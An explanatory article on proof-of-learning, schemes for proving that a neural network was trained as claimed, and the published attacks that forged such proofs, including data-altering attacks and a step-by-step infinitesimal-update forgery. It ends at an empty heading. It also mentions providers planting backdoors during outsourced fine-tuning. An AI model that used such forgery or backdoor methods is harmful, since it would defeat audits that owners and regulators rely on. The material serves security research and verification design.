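# Proof-of-learning: proving that a model was trained as claimed, and how such proofs have been faked

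## What does it mean to prove that a model was trained?

Proof-of-learning is a family of methods that let the party who trained a machine-learning model show somebody else that the training happened as described. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name and the first protocol. A trained model is a file of numbers with no record of how they were produced, so a company that spent months computing them and a thief who copied them hold identical files. The party claiming to have trained the model is called the *prover*, and the party checking the claim is the *verifier*.

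Repeating the training and comparing the results would test a developer's claim, but for large models this costs too much. Shavit (2023) estimates in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, or about 3,640 days of work for one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip at full speed, and GPT-3 is small by today's standards. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that audited developers by repeating all their training would have to spend as much on computing as all of them combined. The verifier therefore needs evidence that takes little computation to check and a lot to fake.

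### What happens during training

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. The developer first sets the weights to random values drawn from a known distribution, a step called *initialization*. The developer also chooses a *loss*, a formula that expresses the gap between the network's answer and the right answer as a single number. Training is a long series of small changes to the weights, made to reduce the loss.

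Each change is a *gradient step*. The program draws a small random set of training examples, a *mini-batch*, and works out the average loss on it. Then it computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, and it moves every weight the other way. In the simplest method, *stochastic gradient descent*, the rule is:

W_t = W_{t−1} − η · ∇L_t(W_{t−1})

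W_t stands for the weights after step t, L_t for the average loss on that step's mini-batch, ∇ for the gradient, and η for the *learning rate*, which sets how far the weights move. A weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2.0 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.48. With 50,000 training images and mini-batches of 128, one pass through the data (an *epoch*) takes 391 steps, and 200 epochs take 78,200.

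Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the final weights depend on every step before them. Proof-of-learning relies on the fact that this sequence of weights takes a lot of computation to produce, and that someone who has only the final weights does not know the rest.

Developers already save a model's weights from time to time in case a machine fails. Each saved copy is a *checkpoint*, and the steps between two consecutive checkpoints form a *segment*. For many models, the weights alone are not enough to resume training. AdamW, a common refinement of gradient descent, adjusts each weight using two running averages of values computed from its past gradients. These averages are the *optimizer state*, and a checkpoint that includes them is three times the size of the weights. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training,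 therefore requires the prover to keep the optimizer state wherever a verifier might need to resume the run.

Training involves randomness in the initialization, in the order of the data, and sometimes inside the network itself. A program derives all of it from a *random seed*, a short number that a generator expands into a long sequence; the same seed always yields the same sequence. Shavit calls the full record a *training transcript*, which contains the seed and other settings, the data in order, and the checkpoints. In principle a verifier could retrace the run from the transcript, but a second run usually produces weights that are close but not identical to the originals. Computers round the result of every addition, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit on an ordinary machine, and different chips add long columns of numbers in different orders. A verifier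 who re-runs a segment therefore has to accept any result within some *tolerance*, written δ. Su and colleagues warn that generous tolerances leave room for cheating, especially when segments are long.

### Hashes and commitments

A *cryptographic hash function* takes a file of any size and returns a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing one digit of one weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same one. A prover who publishes the hash of a checkpoint in March therefore cannot present a different checkpoint in June and claim it is the March one. Publishing such a value is called a *commitment* because it fixes the data without disclosing them.

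A prover can commit to many files with one short string. The prover hashes each file, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left, the root of a Merkle tree. To show that one checkpoint out of a million was included, the prover sends that checkpoint and 20 other hashes, and the verifier recomputes the path up to the root. A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can make, shows who made the commitment, and a public timestamp shows when.

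Committing to a file doesn't show how the prover made it. Anyone can commit to invented checkpoints as easily as to real ones, which is why *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) separates proving that a training process took place from reporting a hash of the final model. A verifier who accepts small differences also has to see the weights themselves, because two honest runs whose weights differ only in the last decimal place have unrelated hashes.

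### Three claims under one word

People who ask for a "proof" of training may want proof of any of three claims. The *correctness* claim is that each set of weights in the record follows from the one before by the stated update rule. The *work* claim is that the prover did the computation. The *origin* claim is that the model came from the claimed data and the claimed party.

Jia and colleagues wanted correctness and work together, and they wrote the economics down as two inequalities. If C_T is the cost of honest training, C_V the cost of verification and C_A the cost of any dishonest route to an accepted proof, then on average C_V ≤ C_T and C_T ≤ C_A. A *spoof* is a proof that breaks the second inequality: it passes verification and cost less to make than honest training. (Other researchers soon found spoofs against the 2021 protocol, which has the prover reveal saved checkpoints and the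 verifier re-run some segments.)

Correctness is easy to achieve without work. A thief can take stolen weights, train them for ten more steps, and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random initialization. Every recorded step is genuine, but the training took almost no computation. The thief could even declare the final weights to be the starting point and train for no steps at all. Work without correctness is also possible, since a contractor can use the full compute budget on a run that secretly departs from the instructions.

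Origin can fail while the other two hold. Suppose a developer trained on data that a rule forbids, then found a permitted dataset that would have led to the same weights by valid steps. A transcript built on the permitted data would replay correctly, and the developer did do the computation. Choi and colleagues call the missing guarantee *proof-of-training-data*. They treat it as strictly harder than proof-of-learning because it has to hold against any adversary with feasible resources, including one who uses more resources than the original run did.

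Proving ownership, the other half of the origin claim, takes more than proving the computation, because a hired worker who ran every training step could prove the computation without owning the model. *SEDULity* (2025), a design for blockchains that replace wasteful puzzles with training, criticizes an earlier scheme of this kind for generating proofs that did not depend on the prover's identity, which left it unable to stop plagiarism. Jia and colleagues propose that the prover encrypt the proof for the verifier, sign it and publish it with a timestamp, so that a copyist cannot claim to have had it first. This does not help an owner who published nothing before the theft.

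*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) keeps roughly the same divisions, listing verification of training data, verification of computing workloads and proof-of-learning as separate unsolved problems. The claim that a model performs well is related to these and easy to mistake for them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a committed checkpoint reaches a stated score on inputs an auditor picks, using an amount of computation that does not grow with the number of training steps. Such a proof may be enough for a buyer who cares only about performance, but it does not show how the model was trained.

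### Who wants such a proof

Jia and colleagues had two users in mind, one of them an owner whose weights have leaked. Somebody else is running the model and says it is theirs, and the owner has to convince a court or an arbitrator. The owner is the prover, and the owner's case depends on the work claim and the ownership half of the origin claim.

The other user is a model owner who wants to spread a training job over machines that belong to strangers. Each machine gets some batches, runs some steps and sends back an update. Some will fail by accident, and others may return garbage on purpose. The roles are now reversed, with the workers as provers and the model's owner as verifier. The owner needs the work to be correct above all, and has little reason to care who can claim authorship.

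A customer who buys fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on the customer's own data) is in a similar position, but with one provider instead of many. Su and colleagues note that the provider can cut costs by dropping part of each batch, reusing old gradients, or computing at lower precision than agreed. A provider can also plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen input. Testing the returned model on standard benchmarks is a poor defence, because in their experiments targeted manipulation changed selected predictions but barely changed overall scores.

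Governments are the most demanding users of these proofs. Shavit compares their problem with nuclear inspection, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Training a harmless model and training a dangerous one use the same chips and differ at most in code and data, so an inspector who only counts chips learns little. A regulator might want to check a run's total computing, the kind of data it used, or the share of steps that used a particular method, and a treaty partner would want to check the same things about a rival state's runs. Both would also want to know that no other run took place. A proof of one declared run cannot show that, so Shavit's plan also has inspectors track the chips.

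Smaller groups want proof of a model's origin for more ordinary reasons. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that licenses training data, which would want assurance that a developer had not trained on a private scrape before adding the trust's data. Liu and Sharma wrote *Training Witnesses* (2026) for readers and reviewers of machine-learning papers, who cannot re-run expensive experiments and would like to know that the test questions were not in the training set.

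Secrecy is a problem for nearly all of these users, because the transcript contains the weights, data and methods that companies guard. Choi and colleagues assume a verifier who can see everything and keep it safe, which is a strong assumption when the parties are rival governments.

### Who would fake one

Whether a scheme counts as secure depends on who is cheating, and the literature covers three kinds of cheater with quite different resources.

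Jia and colleagues assume that the *thief* has the final weights, the architecture, the loss, the optimizer and its settings, and the full training set, which the thief may alter. The thief doesn't have the owner's randomness (the seed, the initial weights, the order of the batches, and the noise of the particular hardware) or the intermediate checkpoints. The thief can try to rebuild the owner's proof, make a different valid one, or assemble an invalid one that passes verification anyway. The thief can also try to derive a slightly different model with the same performance and make a proof for that one instead. These attacks count as spoofing only if they take less work than training.

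A *shirker* is a worker or provider who skips part of the assigned job. Shirkers have a large advantage over thieves because they have the true starting weights, the real data, the exact task and complete control of the machine, so they only need to hide the gaps in a real training history. Su and colleagues also assume that the adversary knows the verification rules in advance but doesn't know, when handing in the results, which parts the verifier will re-run. Since most shirkers want to save money, a scheme can deter them financially, for instance by requiring a deposit that they lose if a check fails. This works less well against a provider who wants to plant a backdoor, because a saboteur may be willing to spend more than an honest provider would.

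The *misreporter* trained the model but lies about how, typically about the data. This is the hardest case, because the misreporter has every genuine checkpoint and seed, may have months to prepare, and can put more work into the lie than into the training, so the inequality C_T ≤ C_A offers no protection. The resulting false record is not strictly a spoof, since it need not take less work than training. Shavit models this party as a *covert adversary*, one who breaks the rule only if they can still appear to comply. Choi and colleagues require a defence to catch checkpoints that the declared data could not have produced, and to stop the misreporter from finding a second dataset on which genuine training would produce the same weights, which is known as *data forging*. They concede that an efficient verifier will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only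 a few examples. Reuel and colleagues consider this a real gap, because a small amount of harmful data can be enough to insert a backdoor.

Researchers have built several kinds of schemes against these adversaries, which differ mainly in what the verifier has to trust. Replaying training from saved checkpoints relies on an honest verifier and on an error tolerance too tight to exploit. Commitments with random checks also assume that the prover cannot predict or influence which parts the verifier will open. In refereed delegation, several parties run the same job and a referee with little computing power settles their disagreements, which works if at least one party is honest. Succinct proofs, some of them zero-knowledge (they reveal nothing beyond the truth of the statement), rely only on cryptographic assumptions but require the prover to do much more computation. Attestation, in which a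 chip signs a statement about the code it ran, adds far less computation, but Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that it suits only settings where the verifier already has some trust in the hardware and its operator.

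## How does a proof by replaying checkpoints work?

The replay scheme of Jia and colleagues is the simplest of these designs because it does not change the training. The prover keeps a log during training, and the verifier checks it if a dispute arises.

### What the prover records

The prover saves the weights every k steps, so a segment is k steps long. For each step, the prover records the dataset positions of the examples in the mini-batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The log also includes the loss function, the optimizer and the method for initializing the weights, and the verifier accepts only algorithms from a known list. The weights make up nearly all of the log's size.

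The program that Jia and colleagues released differs from the protocol in a few details. It saves the optimizer's state and the learning-rate schedule with each checkpoint, every 100 steps by default. It also hashes the whole dataset once, whereas the protocol hashes each batch. This is simpler, but a verifier needs the whole dataset to check the hash.

The hashes matter most when the data are private, because the prover then publishes only the hashes and hands over the examples when a verifier asks for them. Jia and colleagues call this *lazy verification*. Without the hashes, a cheat could publish invented checkpoints and then search, before a dispute, for data that lead from one to the next.

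The prover encrypts the finished log with the verifier's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the verifier can decrypt. The prover then signs and timestamps the encrypted log, and may publish only the signature. To begin verification, the verifier checks the signature, decrypts the log, and turns to the first checkpoint.

### Where the run started

A prover who claims to have started from random weights has to show initial weights that look random. Standard recipes draw each layer's weights from a normal or uniform distribution whose width depends on the layer's size, so the verifier knows which distribution to expect. The verifier checks each layer with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible value, it compares the share of the layer's weights below that value with the share the claimed distribution predicts, and takes the largest gap between the two. The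 gap gives a p-value, the probability that weights drawn from the claimed distribution would show a gap at least that big. If any layer's p-value falls below a chosen level, the verifier rejects the whole proof.

Jia and colleagues measured how quickly training makes a network's weights fail this test. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier with about 270,000 weights, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. They trained the much larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of photographs in a hundred classes. At a significance level of 0.01, ResNet-20 failed after seven steps on average, when its accuracy was 10.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. ResNet-50 failed after one step. A thief therefore can't pass off unaltered stolen weights as a lucky random start.

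The test can reject honest random starts and accept starts that aren't random. Jia and colleagues would correct the significance level for multiple tests only when a recipe doesn't initialize the layers independently, but independent layers need the correction too. Without it, with 20 layers and a level of 0.01, about 18% of honest random starts (1 − 0.99²⁰) would fail in at least one layer. The test also checks only the distribution of values within a layer, not which weight holds which value, so passing it is necessary but not sufficient for a random start.

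Developers often start from weights already trained on another task instead of random ones. In that case, Jia and colleagues require a *chain of trust*, in which the prover attaches an earlier proof for the starting weights, which may rest on another proof, and so on back to a random start. A verifier who has already checked the earlier proof only looks it up. The chance of passing multiplies along the chain, so if each honest proof passes with probability 0.95, a chain of five passes with probability 0.77. Jia and colleagues accept that this rules out very long chains, and they did not test any. A developer can't complete the chain if the starting model's maker published no proof.

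### Replaying the largest updates

The verifier then works through the run one epoch at a time:

1. Compute the distance between each checkpoint and the next, which is the size of the *update* in that segment.
2. Sort the updates of the epoch by size and pick the Q largest.
3. For each of these, check the hashes of the data, load the checkpoint at the start of the segment, and run k training steps with the recorded batches and settings.
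4. Compare the result, W′_{t+k}, with the recorded checkpoint W_{t+k}, and accept if d(W′_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) ≤ δ.

One failed check is enough to reject the proof. The distance d can be measured in several ways. The most familiar is the l2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. Jia and colleagues also tried the sum of absolute differences, the largest difference in any one weight, and a measure of the angle between the two sets of weights.

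The verifier checks the largest updates because honest updates tend to be small, since a step that is too long overshoots the point where the loss is lowest. A forger who skips work has to cover the missing distance somewhere, which should produce an unusually large update. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) write in a blog post on the protocol, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, that checking the largest one or two updates per epoch was enough against every forgery they had tried, but this doesn't show that it would work against others. In a later paper by much the same group, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out that the rule would be safe only if an invalid update anywhere in the run always made at least one of the checked updates invalid too. Choosing updates by size doesn't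 guarantee this.

### What it costs to store and to check

If a run has E epochs of S steps, and one set of weights takes up |W| bytes, then the checkpoints take up

(E · S / k) · |W|

bytes, plus the dataset if the prover keeps it for lazy verification. The verifier replays Q segments per epoch, or E · Q · k steps in all. As a share of the original E · S steps, that is Q · k / S.

Jia and colleagues trained both networks for 200 epochs of 390 steps, counting only full batches of 128, so a run took 78,000 steps. At four bytes per weight, one ResNet-20 checkpoint is about 1.08 megabytes. The table gives the resources needed for four values of k when the verifier replays one update per epoch (Q = 1). The last column uses Jia and colleagues' formula, 1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E, for the share of the training data that a verifier should expect to see.

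| k (steps per segment) | Checkpoints | Storage, ResNet-20 | Steps replayed | Share of training repeated | Training data the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 200 | 0.26% | 40% |
| 12 | 6,500 | 7 GB | 2,400 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 780 | 0.84 GB | 20,000 | 26% | practically all |
| 390 | 200 | 0.22 GB | 78,000 | 100% | all |

Doubling the interval k halves the storage but doubles the replay. Jia and colleagues stress that a prover who already saves a checkpoint every epoch needs no extra storage for the proof. But each segment is then a whole epoch, as in the last row, so replaying the largest update of each epoch means repeating the entire training run.

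The larger network, ResNet-50 with a hundred output classes, has about 23.7 million weights, so each checkpoint takes 95 megabytes. Storing all the checkpoints takes 7.4 terabytes at k = 1 and 19 gigabytes at k = 390. Saving the weights at half precision, as Jia and colleagues suggest, halves these figures. Saving the optimizer's state as well, as their program does, doubles them. The verifier also has to receive every checkpoint, including those it will never replay, because it can't rank the updates without them.

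Jia and colleagues list constant size among the desirable properties of a proof, but the size of theirs grows in proportion to the length of the run. They considered storing hashes of the checkpoints instead but rejected this because hashes cannot be compared within a tolerance.

As the data column shows, the verifier ends up with about 20,000 of the 50,000 photographs even at k = 1, which is a problem for anyone with a private dataset. Jia and colleagues suggest that the prover and verifier could compute jointly on encrypted data, which would take more computation, but they did not build this.

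### Setting the tolerance

Jia and colleagues call the gap between the replayed and the recorded weights the *reproduction error*. They compare it with a *reference distance*, d_ref, which is how far apart two models end up when they share an architecture and a dataset but start from different random weights and see the data in a different order. Two models that far apart are unrelated for practical purposes. The tolerance has to sit in between:

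largest reproduction error < δ < d_ref

On CIFAR-10 the reference distance was 71.4 in l2, which for 270,000 weights is a typical difference of about 0.14 per weight. The largest error when replaying one step at a time was about 0.001 of the reference distance, or 0.07. So the condition allows any tolerance between 0.07 and 71, and the security of the scheme depends heavily on which value the verifier chooses. In their blog post, Jia and colleagues set the tolerance, δ, at about a hundredth of the reference distance, which here would be about 0.7.

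Jia and colleagues also suggest a rule of thumb that avoids measuring d_ref, which is to set δ to the average size of a few gradient updates. This looks too generous. If k = 1, a cheater can record the same weights twice in a row, as if a step had changed nothing. The verifier's replay moves away from those weights by one ordinary update, so the fake step passes whenever that update is smaller than δ.

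Measuring d_ref properly requires training at least one more model from scratch. In a one-off dispute over a single large model, this takes as much compute as the training the verifier hoped not to repeat. The measurement is worthwhile only if many proofs share the same architecture, dataset and settings.

The tolerance δ can't be too tight either, because an honest proof has to pass every check. Jia and colleagues write the chance of accepting a proof as the product of the chances of accepting each replayed segment. With 200 segments, a δ that accepts an honest segment 99.9% of the time accepts an honest proof 82% of the time. At 99% per segment, it accepts an honest proof only 13% of the time. The lower bound on δ is therefore the largest error in the run, not the typical one. Fang and colleagues add that a fixed δ makes sense only if the noise behaves the same way at every step, an assumption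 they call an oversimplification.

### How well replay reproduced real training

The main experiment compared short replays with long ones, measuring each error as a fraction of d_ref. On CIFAR-10, replaying a single step gave an l2 error of about 0.001. Replaying the whole run gave 0.955, even with the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order, so the second run finished almost as far from the first as an unrelated model would have. On CIFAR-100 the two errors were 0.002 and 0.815. A verifier who retrained the model from the log and compared only the final weights would therefore reject honest provers, which is the practical reason for checking segment by segment.

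A prover can try to remove the noise by using the deterministic mode in software libraries, which restricts a program to operations that give the same result each time. For ResNet-20, this reduced the whole-run error from 0.955 to 0.569, which is still far too high for verification. It also made training much more computationally demanding and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. For ResNet-50, it made almost no difference (0.816 against 0.815), probably because the mode doesn't cover the main source of noise in that network.

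Replaying shorter segments gave smaller errors. On CIFAR-10, replaying one epoch at a time gave a smaller error than using deterministic mode over the whole run, with no loss of speed or accuracy. At k = 12, the learning rate hardly affected the error until the rate reached 1, where training itself becomes unstable and tiny differences grow quickly.

These results support the claim that an honest prover will pass, for image classifiers of this size. They include no language model.

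### Why forging was supposed to be expensive

A thief who holds the final weights can try to rebuild the owner's log exactly, work backwards from the weights to a plausible starting point, or train a model forwards while steering it towards those weights. Jia and colleagues respond to all three attacks, but their responses vary widely in strength.

They have a theorem against exact rebuilding. They write a training step with its hardware noise as

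W_{t+1} = W_t − η · ∇L_t + z_t

and assume that the noise terms z_t are independent and follow the same distribution at every step. Each new set of weights then depends on the past only through the current one. *Entropy* measures, in bits, how uncertain an outcome is, and under these assumptions every step adds the same amount, namely the entropy of one noise term. The entropy of the whole path therefore grows linearly with the number of steps, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially. If each step added a single bit, a run of 78,000 steps could take 2^78,000 equally likely paths, and no thief will hit on the owner's by luck.

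The theorem is sound given its assumption about the noise, but it covers less than the security claim needs. A thief can use any path the verifier accepts, not just the owner's, and counting paths doesn't measure how hard it is to find an acceptable one. The theorem also depends on the noise as its only source of entropy. Jia and colleagues observe that better random-number generators might remove most of the noise, which they welcome because replays would become more exact. Without the noise, though, the owner's only secrets would be the starting weights and the order of the batches.

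For working backwards, the thief has to undo gradient steps. Given W_t, the thief looks for a W_{t−1} that satisfies

W_{t−1} − W_t − η · ∇L(W_{t−1}) = 0

The unknown weights appear inside the gradient, so no formula gives them for a deep network, and the thief has to guess, check and improve the guess. Each check computes a gradient, which is the main work of a training step. Undoing one step therefore takes at least as much computation as training one step, and undoing all 78,000 takes at least as much as the original run. This argument is not a theorem, because the thief might undo the run in fewer, longer steps.

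Jia and colleagues addressed the gap by experiment. They reversed 50 training steps on LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, and repeated each trial 35 times. With learning rates above 0.0001, the error grew quickly after a few steps and the reconstructed log was invalid. Reversing the steps took at least ten times as much work as training. On the two larger networks, the l2 error over 50 reconstructed steps averaged 0.048 of the reference distance for CIFAR-10 and 0.016 for CIFAR-100. A tolerance of 0.01 would reject both averages, though the CIFAR-100 one only narrowly, and a tolerance of 0.05 would accept both. The reconstructed starting weights also failed the randomness test by a wide margin, with p-values around 10⁻²⁸ in the worst layer on CIFAR-10.

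By a second theorem, the backward path has at least as much entropy as the forward one, and strictly more if several earlier states could have led to the same weights. Jia and colleagues suspect from the spread in their trials that this is the case for deep networks, but they leave the proof to others. Security depends on how much computation it takes to work backwards, and here they offer only a conjecture that undoing a run by numerical root-finding will always take at least as much computation as training. They say they know of no way to prove it.

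For the forward direction, the evidence consists of experiments and arguments. The forgery that takes the least computation joins two genuine logs end to end. The thief trains a fresh network for a few steps from a random start, and separately fine-tunes the stolen model for one epoch. Every step in the combined log is real except the jump between the two. A verifier who replayed 200 of the 78,000 steps at random would find the jump with probability 1 in 390. Replaying the largest update of each epoch finds it at once, because in the experiment the jump was about as large as the reference distance and far larger than any genuine update.

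Jia and colleagues described a way around this check. A thief who knows Q can train with a very large learning rate for Q steps in every epoch, so that the verifier checks only those genuine steps. They suggest using a larger Q, adding some random checks, or testing the model's accuracy along the way, since the large steps would probably ruin it. They did not test any of these remedies.

The thief could also try to shrink the jump by steering the fresh training towards the stolen weights. The thief could add a term to the loss that rewards closeness to those weights, but would have to declare it in the log, and the verifier would reject a loss that contains the final weights. Hiding the steering in the training data, say by altering the photographs, is harder to rule out. Jia and colleagues argue that ordinary optimization can't do this, because the distance to the stolen weights has no gradient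 with respect to the data. That holds only if the current weights are treated as fixed. The weights after a step depend on the data used in that step, and later attackers used this dependence to optimize the data. Fang and colleagues, who include most of the people behind the original protocol, concede that the protocol came without a formal security analysis, and they forged proofs with a fraction of the resources that earlier forgeries had needed.

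## How were replay proofs faked cheaply?

The first forgeries that passed verification appeared within months of the protocol. An honest prover produces checkpoints by training on data. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a thief who invents the checkpoints first, then alters the training data until a replay matches them. Jia and colleagues had allowed for a thief who changes the dataset, and a verifier who has never seen the owner's data can't tell that the thief has altered it.

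The method comes from research on *adversarial examples*, which are images with faint noise added so that a classifier mislabels them. The attacker changes the image and leaves the network's weights alone. Zhang and colleagues change images to control the resulting gradient, and therefore the direction and size of a training step.

### Altering the data to fit invented checkpoints

Their simplest version, Attack I, tries to reach the stolen weights in a single jump. The thief trains honestly from a random start for a small number of steps, T′ − 1, and arrives at weights that have nothing to do with the stolen ones, W_T. The thief then takes one more batch of pictures X, adds noise R, and adjusts R to make this sum as small as possible:

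d(W_{T′−1} − η · ∇L(X + R), W_T) + d(R, 0)

The first term is the distance between the stolen weights and the weights that a training step on the altered images would produce. The second term keeps the noise small. If the first term fell below the tolerance δ, one altered batch would replace the rest of the training run.

Attack I failed. On CIFAR-10 the forgery took 4,591 seconds, about as long as the 4,607 seconds of honest training. Its l2 reproduction error was 0.28 of the reference distance, compared with 0.03 for the honest proof. On CIFAR-100 the forgery took longer than training, and its error was twice that of the honest proof. Fang and colleagues also tried the attack and couldn't make it converge. They point out that a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, all whole numbers from 0 to 255, while an update to ResNet-20 has 270,000 components that can take any value. This difference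 in number explains only part of the failure, because a batch of 128 pictures has 393,216 pixel values, more than the network has weights. It is a better explanation for ResNet-50, which has 23.7 million weights.

Attack II avoids the jump by exploiting δ, the tolerance that allows for hardware noise. The thief places the invented checkpoints so close together that each lies within δ of the next, and doctors the data so that training on it barely changes the weights. When the verifier loads checkpoint W_t and trains on the doctored batches, the weights stay within δ of the recorded W_{t+k}, so the check passes.

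The route needs a starting point that looks random but lies near the stolen weights. Zhang and colleagues draw one random value per weight from the distribution the verifier expects, then assign the values by rank, so that the largest random value goes where the largest stolen weight is, and so on. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can't detect this reordering because it ignores the order of the values. The thief then divides the distance from this start to W_T into equal parts.

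Making a training step leave the weights almost unchanged is much easier than making it move them a long way, because the thief only has to reduce the loss on images that the network already classifies fairly well. On CIFAR-10, ten rounds of adjusting the noise reduced a batch's loss from 0.43 to 0.04 and the squared norm of its gradient from 61 to 0.12.

Zhang and colleagues measure the work in gradient computations. Each step of the forged run takes one for the update and three for each of the ten rounds, or 31 in all. Honest training takes 78,000 steps with one gradient each, so by this count the forgery saves work if the forged run has fewer than 78,000 / 31 ≈ 2,516 steps. A thief can claim such a short run because the protocol does not require the forged run to be as long as the real one.

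Attack III adjusts all the batches of a segment together, which cuts the count to 31 / k per step. This works because the weights barely move within a segment, so the gradient at its start is almost the same as at every later step. Zhang and colleagues prove that the extra error is at most η²αβ(k−1)(k−2)/2, where α and β are upper bounds on the first and second derivatives of the loss. At k = 100, the forged run could in theory have up to 251,600 steps and still save work. In practice, the saving was smaller because a hundred batches didn't fit into the chip's memory and the program had to load them in turn.

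The experiments used the two networks from the original study, with k = 100, plus a ResNet-18 trained on 13,000 images from ten classes of ImageNet, a large photo collection. The table lists the lengths of the forged runs that worked.

| Data and network | Honest steps | Attack II, forged steps | Attack III, forged steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 78,000 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 1,000 to 6,000 |
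| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 78,000 | 1,300 to 1,700 | 1,500 to 4,000 |
| ImageNet (ten classes), ResNet-18 | 20,200 | 500 to 3,000 | 500 to 18,000 |

Below the lower limit, the checkpoints are too far apart, and the forgery has a larger reproduction error than an honest proof. Above the upper limit, the forgery takes longer to make than the original training took. The upper limits come from measured running times, so they don't match the count of 2,516 exactly. If running time grows in proportion to the number of steps, the shortest working Attack II forgery took about a quarter of the training time on CIFAR-10 and about three quarters for the larger network on CIFAR-100. Both meet the definition of a spoof, but the thief saved little time on the larger network.

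Zhang and colleagues also tested other signs of forgery that a verifier might look for. A thief can make the accuracy of the invented checkpoints rise as it would in an honest run by adding more noise to the early ones. Checking whether one party's dataset is an altered copy of the other's doesn't help either, because the forgery still passed when the owner trained on one half of CIFAR-10 and the thief forged with the other half. Forging on a Tesla T4, the weakest of the four chips tested, took less time than training on a V100, the strongest.

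### The dispute over the checkpoint interval

Some of the original protocol's designers replied in a blog post, *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, by Fang, Jia and colleagues. They noticed that even the honest proofs in the attack paper had errors ten times smaller than their own at the same k. They had only seen errors that small when they created and checked a proof on the same machine, and suspected that Zhang and colleagues had done this. If so, the thief in the experiments was using the verifier's computer. They had no code to check this with at the time.

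Their main objection was that the verifier should set the checkpoint interval, k, and on CIFAR-100 the attack failed at k = 10. Their later paper adds that Zhang and colleagues had used a tolerance, δ, of 0.1 of the reference distance there, so a model could be off by that much after a hundred steps and still pass. When Fang and colleagues cut both k and δ by a factor of ten, the optimization no longer converged. They attribute this to the tiny constants that software adds to some layers to avoid numerical errors when computing the loss. Because of these constants, even a perfectly classified picture produces a small gradient, so the model's weights keep changing slightly, and a tight enough tolerance detects the change.

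The objection is correct about who should choose k, but k = 100 was an ordinary choice. It is the default in Jia and colleagues' released code, and they had recommended an even longer interval, one epoch, because it needs no extra storage. For ResNet-50, lowering k from 100 to 10 raises checkpoint storage from 74 to 740 gigabytes.

The two groups also disagree about how much compute Attack II takes. The attack has to differentiate a gradient, and Fang and colleagues found that this takes more than twenty times as long as computing an ordinary gradient. They estimate that each round of adjustment takes as much compute as 43 *forward passes* (one forward pass runs a batch through the network once, and a normal training step is equivalent to about three). With ten rounds, a forged step would take the equivalent of 431 forward passes, so a thousand forged steps would take almost twice as much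 compute as the whole honest run on CIFAR-10, and the attack wouldn't count as a spoof. The running times that Zhang and colleagues measured contradict this, and neither group explains the difference.

### Forging a proof without any training

In the blog post Fang and colleagues had called the protocol's weaknesses easy to fix once the thief can't get at the training data. This was too optimistic, as their own paper showed. Their *infinitesimal update attack* needs no data and no optimization:

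1. Draw a random start and place the checkpoints on a straight line from there to the stolen weights, with gaps much smaller than δ.
2. Write a learning rate into the log that is so small that k training steps move the weights by much less than δ, whatever the gradients are.
3. Fill in everything else, including the training data, with random values.

When the verifier replays a segment with the declared learning rate, the weights stay where they were. The next recorded checkpoint is within δ of them, so the check passes. The thief gets the same result as in Attack II by writing one number into the log. This works because the verifier takes the learning rate from the prover and cannot check that anyone trained with it.

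A smaller k doesn't help against this attack. If D is the distance from the random start to the stolen weights and the thief claims T steps, neighbouring checkpoints are D · k / T apart, so the gaps shrink in proportion to k. If D is about one reference distance and T is 78,000, each gap is 0.0013 of the reference distance with k = 100. With k = 1 it is 0.000013, far below the error of about 0.001 that Jia and colleagues measured for honest single steps. Gaps that small fall within any fixed tolerance loose enough for honest provers. A thief who doesn't know δ can also claim a longer run, which takes almost no extra work.

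The forgery takes one arithmetic operation per weight for each checkpoint, which Fang and colleagues bound at one forward pass. At k = 100 that is at most 780 forward passes, or about 0.3% of the roughly 234,000 that honest training takes. They estimate that Attack II needs more than forty times as much computation. They tested the forgery against a verifier who replays every update with δ fixed at 0.008 of the reference distance, and the error stayed far below δ on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Attack II also passed this test, but its errors on CIFAR-100 were more than ten times larger than the forgery's.

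Anyone who has the final weights and knows the architecture can mount this attack. Honest developers often lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, so banning tiny rates would require a cut-off that separates honest rates from forged ones. Lowering δ would reject honest steps. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, include the attack in their catalogue of forgeries and write that nobody had yet repaired the flaw in replay-based schemes.

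### Choosing what the verifier checks

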